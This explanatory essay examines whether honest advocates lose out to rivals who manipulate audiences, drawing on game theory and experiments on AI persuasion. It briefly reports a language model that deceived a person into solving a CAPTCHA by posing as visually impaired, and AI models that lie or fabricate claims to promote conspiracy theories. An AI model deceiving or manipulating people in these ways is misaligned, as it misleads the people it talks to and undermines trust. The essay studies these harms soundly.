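# Honest Persuasion When Rivals Manipulate: One-Sided Restraint Among Advocates of Competing Values

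## What is the problem of one-sided restraint?

One-sided restraint is the position of a value advocate who argues honestly while a rival is free to manipulate the same audience. Value advocates are people or groups that try to spread their moral or political values to others, such as missionaries, political parties and animal welfare charities. Some of them practice restraint, which means using only persuasion that works by giving people good reasons. This restraint may put them at a disadvantage and benefit their rivals.

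Suppose a region is about to vote on whether to ban cages for laying hens, and a third of voters are undecided. The campaign for the ban publishes only claims it can support, shows only genuine footage and corrects its mistakes in public. The campaign against it invents a farmer ruined by a similar ban, fills local forums with accounts that pose as residents, and sends each nervous voter the story that will frighten them most. The second campaign is a lone manipulator, meaning a side that manipulates while its rival holds back. If its methods work, it wins some voters who would have supported the ban had both campaigns argued honestly. The problem would be the same if the campaigns' tactics were reversed, regardless of which side is right about the ban.

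One-sided restraint could amount to unilateral disarmament. A reader's comment under Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describes human populations as territory that ideologies fight over. If AI makes propaganda and censorship cheaper and more effective for whoever has the latest tools, the commenter expects ideologies with those tools to win over followers of ideologies without them, as well as people who had no ideology before. The comparison with weapons is loose, because an honest advocate still has arguments and a manipulator may lose an audience that notices the manipulation. But if manipulation is strong enough, the honest side will still lose.

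### Truth-tracking persuasion and manipulation

An advocate who exercises restraint uses truth-tracking persuasion and avoids manipulation. Truth-tracking persuasion uses methods that are more likely to succeed when the claim is true or well supported. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, so its success doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

In a hypothetical case, an advocate who presents the evidence for a claim and lets listeners question it persuades 30 in 100 if the claim is true and 10 in 100 if it is false, because questioning tends to expose false claims. A faked video persuades 40 in 100 either way. An advocate who gives up the video therefore loses 10 listeners in 100 even when the claim is true. But the first method's success is evidence for the claim, because it is three times as likely to persuade a listener if the claim is true, while the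 video's success is no evidence because it is equally likely either way.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) loosely groups the proposed definitions. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target cannot see the influence. That fits misdirection but not nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Another account treats manipulation as trickery, as when Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Nagging doesn't fit that account either, so some philosophers also count pressure that stops short of coercion, such as a doctor letting a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. Others doubt that any definition can cover all the cases.

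Moti Gorin's proposal, which Noggle quotes, that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" is the closest to what matters here. Claudia Mills similarly writes that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". The definition above keeps this idea but drops the word "deliberately". Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps whichever ones bring in more votes for a candidate. It may well settle on tricks that nobody chose. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the possibility that developers who reward a language model for persuading people will get arguments whose force they cannot explain. An advocate who tells such a system to win votes without checking how it does so has not practised restraint, even with good intentions.

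Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly use a simpler division. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) split persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, and it is called deception when it instils false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the division is hard to maintain in practice, as with a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

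Rational persuasion in this sense can still go wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, who cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Because even honest advocates will sometimes spread errors, truth-tracking persuasion only has to succeed *more often* when the claim is true than when it is false.

When a claim concerns values, it is less obvious what persuasion should track, since people disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that some moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences from it. Other disagreements may come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise once shown them. Persuasion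 can track facts and consistency whether or not moral claims can be true. It is harder to say what it should track in the disagreements that remain. Another commenter under Barnes's essay observes that it is easy to ask people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody has much idea what makes such an argument correct. In disputes about values, the test therefore has to be mostly whether a claim is "well supported", and honest people will disagree about which claims are.

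### Hard cases

A useful check is to ask whether the same method would have worked just as well if the claim were false. The invented farmer clearly would have, but other tactics are harder to judge.

True but selective facts are probably the most common of these. Jones and Bergen see no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation here. Every speaker leaves things out, so selection alone cannot be wrong, but that does not make every selection acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about the framing of choices. A passenger in a packed subway car is bound to bump into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. It seems to matter whether the audience knows that the facts have been selected. Almost any claim has some true facts in its favour, so an audience that mistakes a selection for the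 whole picture can be persuaded whether or not the claim is true. A defence lawyer is just as selective, but the jurors know this and also hear the prosecution, and a lawyer with a false case usually has fewer facts to select from.

Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion fits the facts. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, but they make a real danger vivid. Few would call it manipulation to invoke the Golden Rule and ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. Fearmongering, by contrast, exaggerates or invents a danger, and El-Sayed and colleagues include presenting isolated incidents as a trend. In the hen campaign, it is fair to show distressing footage from a typical farm, but not to show such footage from the worst farm in the country without saying that the farm is exceptional.

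Personal targeting is fairly innocent on its own. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest in risk among the mechanisms they examine, though they add that the ranking is not an exact science. Telling a hurried commuter that the train is fast and an environmentalist that it is clean gives each of them a true and relevant reason to take it. The danger comes from the messages that targeting can deliver. A system that can identify people prone to anxiety can also send them a frightening version of the message. Targeting also lets a campaign make incompatible promises to different groups, though this stops working once the groups tell each other what they were promised.

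High-volume persuasion is a problem because repeating an argument adds no evidence for it. Jones and Bergen cite psychological research suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable, because it becomes familiar, and AI makes such exposure easy to produce. Sending a good argument to a million people who have not heard it is still truth-tracking persuasion, but the extra effect of sending it to the same person forty times comes from familiarity, which a false claim can acquire just as easily. Volume also becomes deceptive when it fakes agreement. Barnes cites estimates that party workers paid to improve sentiment towards the Chinese Communist Party write about 0.5% of Chinese social media posts, and a reader who takes those posts for independent opinion has a false belief about what other people think.

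Whether undisclosed AI authorship is deceptive depends on whether the audience is relying on the speaker or only on the argument. El-Sayed and colleagues put misrepresentation of identity and unmarked synthetic content in their highest-risk category. They mention a language model that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, by pretending to be a human with a visual impairment. That is clearly deceptive, and so is a machine-written testimonial from a nurse who does not exist. But it seems too strict to call a candidate deceptive for checking an AI-drafted speech and delivering it under her own name, because listeners can weigh her arguments as well as they could have weighed a human speechwriter's.

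Labelled satire is not manipulation as long as viewers understand the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that playing on the emotions in drama and misdirection in a game seem not to be wrong at all, and the natural explanation is that everyone involved knows what is going on. A fake video of a politician that viewers recognise as a joke gives them no false belief about what the politician did. If someone removes the label and shares the clip, new viewers may form a false belief.

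Even persuasion by reasons can involve manipulation, according to the philosopher Colin Marshall. His *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* argues that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying on good terms with their family or church. A persuader can ignore those reasons, which is insensitive, or bring them into the open, which is uncivil because it implies that the listener has not been thinking straight. The persuader can also work on them quietly while appearing to discuss the evidence, which Marshall counts as a form of manipulation, at least until something excuses it. An honest campaign comes close to this if it picks a local farmer as its spokesman so that agreeing with him will feel safe, even if every word he says is true. Marshall still describes himself as pro-persuasion, and concludes only that there is a presumption against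 such attempts, which good enough reasons can defeat. Sticking to true statements is therefore not enough for an advocate who practises restraint.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

In a collective action problem, each member of a group does better by making a certain choice, but everyone is worse off if they all make it. Suppose one person at a seated concert stands up to see better. The people behind can no longer see, so they stand too. Soon everyone is standing, less comfortable than before and with much the same view, and anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

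Rival advocates may be in the same position. If both hen campaigns fake footage and invent residents, their efforts may largely offset each other; Jones and Bergen mention this possibility for AI-written messages on two sides of an argument. Voters would also learn to distrust real footage and real residents, which would hurt both campaigns. Each might prefer that nobody cheat but still be unwilling to stop first. Whether they are in this position depends on how much a lone manipulator gains and how much the loss of trust hurts it. If they are, urging advocates to be honest will mostly affect those already inclined to be honest, and the others will face weaker opposition.

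### Why the result might last

Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with a contest that, unlike an ordinary vote, might not be repeated. They assume that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the achievable value, and ask what could stop humanity from reaching one even if most people, in good conditions, would come to aim for it. Their list of "blockers" in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* includes extinction, a future that evolutionary forces shape without anyone choosing it, and wrong views that spread better than correct ones. Some ideas might be so contagious that people who consider them usually adopt them, and might also discourage people from changing their minds later. The last blocker on the list is early lock-in. Lock-in is an event after which the values that govern the future are very hard to change. If it comes early, the people making the most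 important decisions may be unable to bring about a very good future even if they try.

Their point about catching ideas is explicitly about *non-moral* views, meaning beliefs about how the world is. It still matters for values, because people who are wrong about whether hens feel pain will probably be wrong about how to treat them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much past progress against discrimination and cruelty came about because the mistreated groups spoke up for themselves, which hens cannot do, so their treatment can depend heavily on advocates.

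They think honest debate would not guarantee a good outcome. They doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view even in good conditions, and they put more hope in bargains between people with different values. But the same blockers threaten those bargains. They also say that procedures for collective decisions differ in how far good reasons determine the outcome. For example, people may vote to show loyalty to their group.

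Barnes, an AI safety researcher, had made the more direct argument about values in 2021. Ideologies already compete, she writes, and the ones that grow tend to be those whose followers work hardest to convert others and to keep their own children from leaving. This is limited because the truth of an idea has some effect on whether it succeeds, and because people pass ideas on imperfectly, so children and converts drift from the original beliefs. Highly persuasive AI would weaken both checks, since followers would copy their ideology more faithfully and its truth would matter less. People who feared that a rival's AI might manipulate them would also have more reason to shut out everything that did not match their existing beliefs. The extreme outcomes Barnes describes are sealed-off ideological communities or stable authoritarian rule, either of which would end the shared reflection through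 which moral views improve. She also suspects that once very persuasive systems are widespread, it will be too late to guarantee truthful AI, because whoever controls those systems could turn any such attempt to their own purposes.

Barnes was far from certain of this. She judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems that pursue power against human wishes, and noted that past alarms about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong. She also thought people should be hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, because evolution would have selected against gullibility. She gave a 15% chance that, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, it would be possible to build an AI that people come to trust above all other sources, even after a warning that it may be lying. She gave 30% each for companion and assistant bots with weaker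 influence over their users' opinions, and called all these numbers "very made-up". She was writing before most of the experiments measuring AI persuasion. Her argument applies even without the strongest systems, because it depends on truth mattering less to which values win, and a lone manipulator with ordinary tools already contributes to that.

People have proposed three remedies for the problem: a reciprocity norm, under which each side restrains itself as long as the other does; defensive epistemic tools, which help an audience notice, check or resist manipulation; and enforceable bans on manipulation.

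## When does holding back hurt the honest side?

Suppose 100 voters are undecided about the ban on cages, and each hen campaign has to choose between honesty and manipulation without knowing what the other will choose. If both are honest, each wins 50 voters. A lone manipulator takes g voters from its honest rival. Each manipulator also makes some voters distrust both campaigns and stay home, so each campaign loses c voters. A lone manipulator then gets 50 + g − c voters and its honest rival gets 50 − g − c. If both manipulate, the gains cancel out but each campaign loses c voters twice, so each gets 50 − 2c.

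The table shows the results for the illustrative values g = 12 and c = 5. Campaign A's voters come first in each cell.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 50 / 50 | 33 / 57 |
| **A manipulates** | 57 / 33 | 40 / 40 |

Campaign A gets more voters by manipulating, whether or not B does. It gets 57 rather than 50 if B is honest, and 40 rather than 33 if B manipulates. B faces the same choice, so both manipulate and get 40 each, though each would have had 50 if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

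Manipulating improves A's result by g − c, which is 7, in both columns. Against an honest rival, the improvement is (50 + g − c) − 50, and against a manipulator it is (50 − 2c) − (50 − g − c). So manipulation is the better choice whenever g exceeds c. Mutual manipulation lowers each campaign's result by 2c, so both prefer mutual honesty whenever c is positive. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both conditions hold.

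If c exceeds g, honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does. With g = 4 and c = 5, a lone manipulator gets 49 voters, but would have had 50 by staying honest. Its honest rival gets 41, but would get only 40 if it manipulated too.

In the original game, holding back causes only part of the honest campaign's loss. The campaign falls from 50 voters to 33 when its rival manipulates, and replying in kind would bring it back only to 40. Restraint therefore accounts for 7 of the 17 lost voters. The rival's manipulation accounts for the other 10, which the honest campaign loses whether or not it replies in kind.

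### Changing the game

Voters sometimes catch a manipulator. Suppose that when only one campaign manipulates, it loses 9 voters on average because of the damage to its reputation, and these voters stay at home. It now gets 48 instead of 57, which is less than the 50 it would get by being honest. The honest campaign still gets only 33. If both campaigns manipulate, neither looks worse than the other, so suppose they still get 40 each.

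Each campaign now wants to be honest if the other is honest, and to manipulate if the other manipulates, which makes this an assurance game. The campaigns can end up both honest, with 50 voters each, or both manipulating, with 40 each, depending on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be honest with probability p, it expects 33 + 17p voters from honesty and 40 + 8p from manipulation. Honesty is better only if p is above 7/9, or about 78%. So two campaigns that would both rather be honest may still manipulate because neither is sure enough that the other will be honest.

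A larger penalty lowers the confidence campaigns need. If a lone manipulator lost 14 voters, they would need only more than 50% confidence. A fine could be more effective, since it could also apply when two campaigns manipulate at once. Rivals who expect to meet again have another reason not to manipulate.

Voters who leave a manipulator may switch to its rival. If all 9 do, the honest campaign gets 42 against a manipulator, more than the 40 it would get by manipulating too. Honesty is then the best reply whether or not the rival manipulates. This is still true if only 8 of the 9 switch. If only 5 do, the honest campaign gets 38, less than the 40 from manipulating, so the game is still an assurance game.

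| Case | Lone manipulator / honest rival | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| g = 12, c = 5 | 57 / 33 | Manipulate |
| g = 4, c = 5 | 49 / 41 | Be honest |
| g = 12, c = 5, and a lone manipulator loses 9 voters | 48 / 33 | Do what the rival does |
| The same, but the 9 voters go to the honest rival | 48 / 42 | Be honest |

In all four cases, mutual honesty gives 50 each and mutual manipulation gives 40 each. "Disarmament" describes the first case well, and also the third when the rival is manipulating. In the second and fourth cases, an honest campaign would hurt itself by starting to manipulate. Telling which case a real contest resembles would require knowing how many people manipulation sways, how much trust it destroys, how often audiences catch it, and where they go when they do.

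Three other facts can change the answer. One is whether the campaigns care about anything except winning the vote. If they care only about their lead over each other, the shared loss doesn't matter, because it falls on both equally. In the first case, a lone manipulator leads by 24 voters, and the campaigns tie if both manipulate or both stay honest. Manipulating then helps a campaign whenever g is positive, and the campaigns have no reason of their own to want a truce, though the public is worse off without one. Even in the last case in the table, the honest campaign loses the vote by 48 to 42, so a campaign that cared only about the vote would manipulate too. Advocates who want their values to last should usually care about more than the vote, because they will also need people's trust afterward.

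Other things being equal, honesty is also harder to sustain in a public debate among many groups than in a contest between two. Suppose each act of manipulation makes 10 voters stay at home, and the competing groups share that loss equally. With two groups, each loses 5 voters, so a trick that gains the manipulator 4 isn't worth it. With twenty, each loses only half a voter, so the same trick leaves the manipulator ahead.

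Finally, the game assumes that an honest debate would end in a draw. If the evidence favours the ban, honest debate might split the voters 65 to 35. Manipulation works whether or not a claim is true, so mutual manipulation might still leave both campaigns with 40. The campaign with the weaker case would then prefer mutual manipulation to mutual honesty and would refuse a truce even if it fully trusted its rival. This applies only if the campaign knows its case is weaker, and advocates seldom believe this.

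### Does a wary audience protect the honest speaker?

Voters know that campaigns exaggerate, so they may disbelieve even a campaign that is telling the truth. This can hurt the honest side, even though the same wariness makes voters harder to trick.

Suppose speakers describe the strength of their case on a scale from 0 to 100. Listeners can't check, but they know that speakers usually add 10 points, so they subtract 10 from every claim. A speaker with a case worth 60 claims 70, and listeners correctly conclude that it is worth 60. An honest speaker with an equally good case claims 60, and listeners wrongly conclude that it is worth 50.

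Economists call this signal jamming. Bengt Holmström developed an early model of it in 1982 for the labour market, where managers work harder to look more talented and employers allow for this when judging them. Stein (1989) applied the idea to share prices in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, managers who care about today's share price can raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that would have paid more later. For example, they might cut back on looking after clients, which saves money now but loses business later. Investors can't see how much a particular firm does this, but they estimate it correctly and mark down the earnings accordingly.

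The share price ends up right, and the managers have sacrificed good investments for nothing. Stopping would still hurt them, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest manager's earnings. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. It would be better if managers didn't inflate their earnings and investors didn't discount them, but as soon as investors took earnings at face value, managers would have a reason to inflate them again.

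The result depends on investors being unable to see the inflation. Stein thinks managers are least likely to sacrifice spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as spending on factories. The pressure also depends on how much investors infer from current earnings. It should be weak for a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet, because this year's earnings are a poor guide to its future. If advocacy is similar, campaigns will exaggerate most when voters rely heavily on what campaigns tell them and can't see how the campaigns arrived at their claims.

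An honest speaker is still at a disadvantage when only some of the others exaggerate. If listeners think that half of all speakers add 10 points, they might subtract 5 from everyone, reading an honest 60 as 55 and an exaggerated 70 as 65. The exaggerator is still 10 points ahead because the discount lowers both speakers by the same amount.

This is one way the shared harm can arise, and it suggests that the two sides may not bear it equally. Exaggerating offsets the discount that listeners apply to what they hear, so the discount may hurt an honest speaker more. In the hen example, suppose that 9 of the 10 voters who lose trust and stay at home would have supported the honest campaign. The lone manipulator would then get 61 voters and its rival 29. A manipulator is deterred only by the part of the harm that it bears itself.

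How much speakers exaggerate depends on how strongly they are deterred from lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a speaker who wants a listener to think more highly of him than the facts justify, but who is deterred more strongly from bigger lies. The deterrent might be the risk of a penalty, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria that Kartik examines, nearly every speaker overstates his case. Because the listener allows for this, a speaker who told the plain truth would lead her to think his case was worse than it is.

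Listeners also lose some information in Kartik's model because the scale has a maximum. If everyone adds 10 points where they can, anyone with a case worth more than 90 will claim 100, and listeners can't tell a 91 from a 99. The more speakers lose by lying, the closer they come to telling the truth. As that loss falls towards zero, more of them make the highest possible claim, and listeners whose interests differ enough from the speakers' learn nothing from them.

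AI makes it easier to fake evidence, so in Kartik's model it would lead to more exaggeration and less informative claims. Kartik assumes that listeners know how hard it is to lie, but in practice, people who haven't noticed that convincing fakes have become easy to make will discount claims too little. Manipulators would then gain by fooling them, at least until those listeners caught up.

Real audiences are certainly worse at discounting than those in the models. In his lecture *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) points out that in standard game theory people ignore an opponent's message if the opponent gives up nothing to send it, yet deception is common and often succeeds. Before D-Day the Allies stationed a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans concentrated on defending Calais while the Allies invaded Normandy.

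Crawford also gives an example in which wariness is the mistake. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is lying in wait. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and is caught. Unlike Kongming, an honest campaigner wants people to believe a true signal, but listeners who expect lies can wrongly dismiss it, as Cao Cao did.

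If honest speakers keep losing out, some may give up. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will only pay a price based on average quality. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who stop selling them. The average quality then falls, so buyers offer even less and more owners drop out. Akerlof adds that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of cheated buyers and the honest business that disappears.

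The same could happen to careful campaigning. Suppose a proper investigation of a farm takes a charity 6 units of effort and produces support worth 10 if everyone believes the report. If people think that 80% of such reports are honest, the support might be worth 8, and the investigation is still worthwhile. If they think that only half are honest, the support is worth 5 and the charity would do better to stop. When honest charities stop, people have even less reason to believe the remaining reports. Groups that make up their reports can carry on longer because making things up takes little effort. Committed advocates may be slower to give up than car dealers because they care about the cause, but they still have to pay for their investigations.

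### When competition informs the audience

In these examples, listeners have nothing to check a claim against. Rival campaigns can give them a point of comparison, and economists have found that under some conditions, arguments between biased parties leave the audience fully informed.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives the classic result for campaigns that can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because anyone can check the documents. If the campaign for the ban leaves out a fact that hurts its case, its rival will bring it up, and vice versa. When their interests are fully opposed, everything that matters comes out, even if the audience isn't suspicious. But this requires that, for each fact, someone who benefits from its disclosure knows it and can prove it.

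Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica reached a more qualified conclusion in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017). In their model, persuaders choose what information to produce, as a campaign might choose which farms to inspect. They can't lie about what they investigated or what they found, because the audience sees both. Competition doesn't always increase the amount of information. It is sure to inform the audience at least as well as collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, only if each persuader alone could add any further information that all of them could have produced together. This condition would fail if egg producers could keep the other campaign's inspectors out of their farms.

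Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic view. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one persuader with two competing persuaders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two revealed more in total than the one did. But participants were again choosing how much to reveal, which is quite different from a contest with invented farmers and faked footage.

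In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) allowed the rivals to lie at a cost. Two senders know the facts and want opposite decisions from a listener who must choose between two options. She would learn nothing if lying had no cost and everything if it were impossible, but when lying is costly, she learns part of what the senders know. Each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so when their reports conflict, she knows that at least one of them is lying but often can't tell which. If the senders are evenly matched, she does best to follow the more extreme report, because bigger lies cost more.

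That policy is bad for honest speakers in close contests. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, worked out how often the listener in this model makes the wrong choice. Suppose the evidence slightly favours the ban. If the campaign for the ban reports this truthfully and the other campaign lies, she always decides against the ban, because the liar only lies when the lie is big enough to win. If the evidence strongly favours one side, both campaigns tell the truth, because a lie big enough to change her mind would do the liar more harm than good. Two evenly matched rivals still inform her better than a single biased source would, at least under Sanesi and Vaccari's method of picking out the likely outcomes.

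Yet they also find that honesty on one side can make both sides honest. If one campaign has a strong enough reason not to lie, both tell the truth, except possibly when the evidence is very nearly balanced. The listener knows in advance that this campaign would hardly ever lie, so she believes it, and the other campaign gains nothing by contradicting it. This is close to the opposite of disarmament. The honest campaign that lost the close contest was also telling the truth, but the listener had no way of knowing that it wasn't exaggerating.

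*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) finds a similar effect among persuaders with separate information. If one of them has a stronger reason not to lie, they all reveal more. The others expect the better information to correct any false impression they create, so they have less reason to create one. But the result assumes that a persuader's benefit rises in proportion to the listener's confidence, and the paper shows that the effect can reverse otherwise. Votes don't fit that assumption well, because making a voter slightly more confident hardly matters unless it changes her vote. Vaccari does find a comparable effect with a listener who chooses between two options, so it may hold for some votes.

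The expense of presenting evidence can undermine the benefits of competition between persuaders. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models persuaders who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. If hiding evidence is costly, for example because a whistleblower might reveal it, each persuader discloses more when the others do. If presenting evidence is costly, each discloses less when the others disclose more. A persuader whose evidence is only just worth presenting expects the others to move the audience towards the truth anyway, so he saves himself the expense. The audience can then be worse off with two opposed persuaders than with one. This could plausibly happen with honest campaigns, which have to pay investigators and lawyers.

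All these models also assume that listeners draw the right conclusions from whatever they hear. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, gives a reason to doubt this even when every fact is public. He proved that it is an NP-complete problem to choose facts from a larger set so that they raise a listener's belief in a claim above a certain level. This means that it is easy to check whether a given selection works, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A listener may therefore accept a persuasive selection that she would never have come up with herself.

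This weakens the argument that rivals will expose whatever a manipulator leaves out. Even if the missing facts are already available, the rival still has to combine them in a way that shows the listener what is wrong. AI can do this for both sides. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that they could train even a small language model to persuade better by choosing what to reveal. Their test audiences were other language models, so it is uncertain how well this would work on people. A restrained advocate can use such a system too, but has to reject misleading selections of facts that a manipulator could use.

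### How can an advocate show restraint?

An honest speaker that wants listeners to stop discounting its claims has to show that it is restrained. Saying so isn't enough, because a manipulator can say the same thing, and listeners will discount that claim too. The speaker needs a signal that a manipulator would lose too much by copying.

Honest advocates could try to gain credibility by visibly spending money. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran an experiment in which people could support their messages by burning money. Senders preferred free messages, but when their interests were further from the listener's, free messages tended to lose credibility, and senders with good news began to burn money to be believed. Burning money is wasteful, and in politics it would favour rich campaigns over honest ones.

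A forfeit would do more to separate honest campaigns from manipulators. Suppose a campaign promises to give up something worth 40 points if an independent panel finds that it has made a false claim. If the panel catches 30% of manipulators and wrongly condemns 2% of honest campaigns, a manipulator who makes the promise loses 12 points on average and an honest campaign loses 0.8. If escaping listeners' discount is worth 10 points, only the honest campaign will make the promise, so listeners can take its claims more or less at face value. Guarantees, which Akerlof mentions as a remedy in markets where buyers can't judge quality, work in much the same way.

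This depends on people trusting the panel. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives an example in which a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest, but doesn't know whether the country's leader has interfered with the report. That possibility makes the report less persuasive even when the leader hasn't interfered. Listeners could discount the verdicts of a panel that the campaign appoints and pays for the same reason.

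A forfeit for false claims also doesn't deter manipulation that uses only true claims, such as unlabelled footage from the worst farm. To rule that out, a campaign would have to let outsiders see how it chose its material, for example by picking farms at random and releasing all the footage. It would also have to disclose its private messages, because a campaign can manipulate voters one at a time while keeping its public advertisements as scrupulous as an honest campaign's.

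## How much persuasive power does honesty give up?

Manipulation is advantageous in the hen campaign only if g, the share of the audience that a lone manipulator takes from its honest rival, is large enough. The experiments so far don't measure g directly, because they don't put an honest persuader and a manipulator in front of the same people. Instead, researchers have AI systems argue, some free to lie and some not, and compare how much each one changes its listeners' views.

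### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The largest set of experiments suggests they don't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then had an AI fact-checker rate more than 466,000 of the models' claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

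Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average conversation with an AI moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group. They estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. It would also make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

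Persuasiveness and inaccuracy rose together in other comparisons too. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. But for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the facts-and-evidence instruction cut the share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

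The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that making more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points *less* persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction, a difference that could easily be chance.

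Neither result settles the matter. The order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions of Llama were almost equally inaccurate. And controlling for the total number of claims leaves out an obvious benefit of lying, that it gives an advocate more claims to make.

A rough calculation shows how large that benefit might be. About 6.6 of the most persuasive AI's 22.1 claims would be inaccurate. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the AI dropped its inaccurate claims without replacing them, it would therefore lose about 2 of its 15.9 points. It would lose less if it replaced them with true ones. The estimate assumes that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion.

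Listeners don't seem to notice which claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which people or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. So a false claim isn't more persuasive than a true one, but a persuader who is willing to lie can always make up more claims.

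### What does a rule against lying cost?

An endless supply of claims should help an advocate most when the facts favor the other side. The most direct test of this is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false, according to fact checks.

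The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and left it free to lie. It raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, still free to lie, and the results were similar. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how many points belief moved towards the AI's side in the second and third experiments.

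| | AI argues against the theory | AI argues for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Free to lie** | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| **Told to be accurate** | 11.0 | 4.6 |

The accuracy rule reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7 points when the AI argued for the theory. When the AI argued against it, the reduction was only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Without the rule, the AI was about equally persuasive on both sides, but with it, the AI was more than twice as persuasive on the side that was usually right.

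Part of the 7-point loss came from the AI failing to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it presented counted against the theory. In the other conversations, it kept 64% of the effect it had when free to lie, so the loss was closer to 4 points.

Applying these numbers to the game between rival campaigns requires assuming that the two sides' effects simply add up, which is a strong assumption because nobody in the experiments heard both sides. If both sides are honest, the audience moves about 6 points away from the theory. If only the side promoting it lies, the audience moves about 1 point towards it. If both lie, the audience moves about 1 point away. The honest side therefore loses about 7 points when its rival lies, and would regain only about 2 by lying too.

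In the hen game, the two campaigns had the same g, but here the side with the weaker case gains several times as much from lying as the side with the stronger case. An advocate whose claims are well supported gives up little by being honest, even when its rival isn't.

But the accuracy rule still allowed the AI promoting conspiracy theories to mislead people with selected true facts. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Costello and colleagues didn't test a rule against misleading selections. Such a rule would presumably remove most of the remaining persuasive power of the side promoting the theory, and much less of the other side's.

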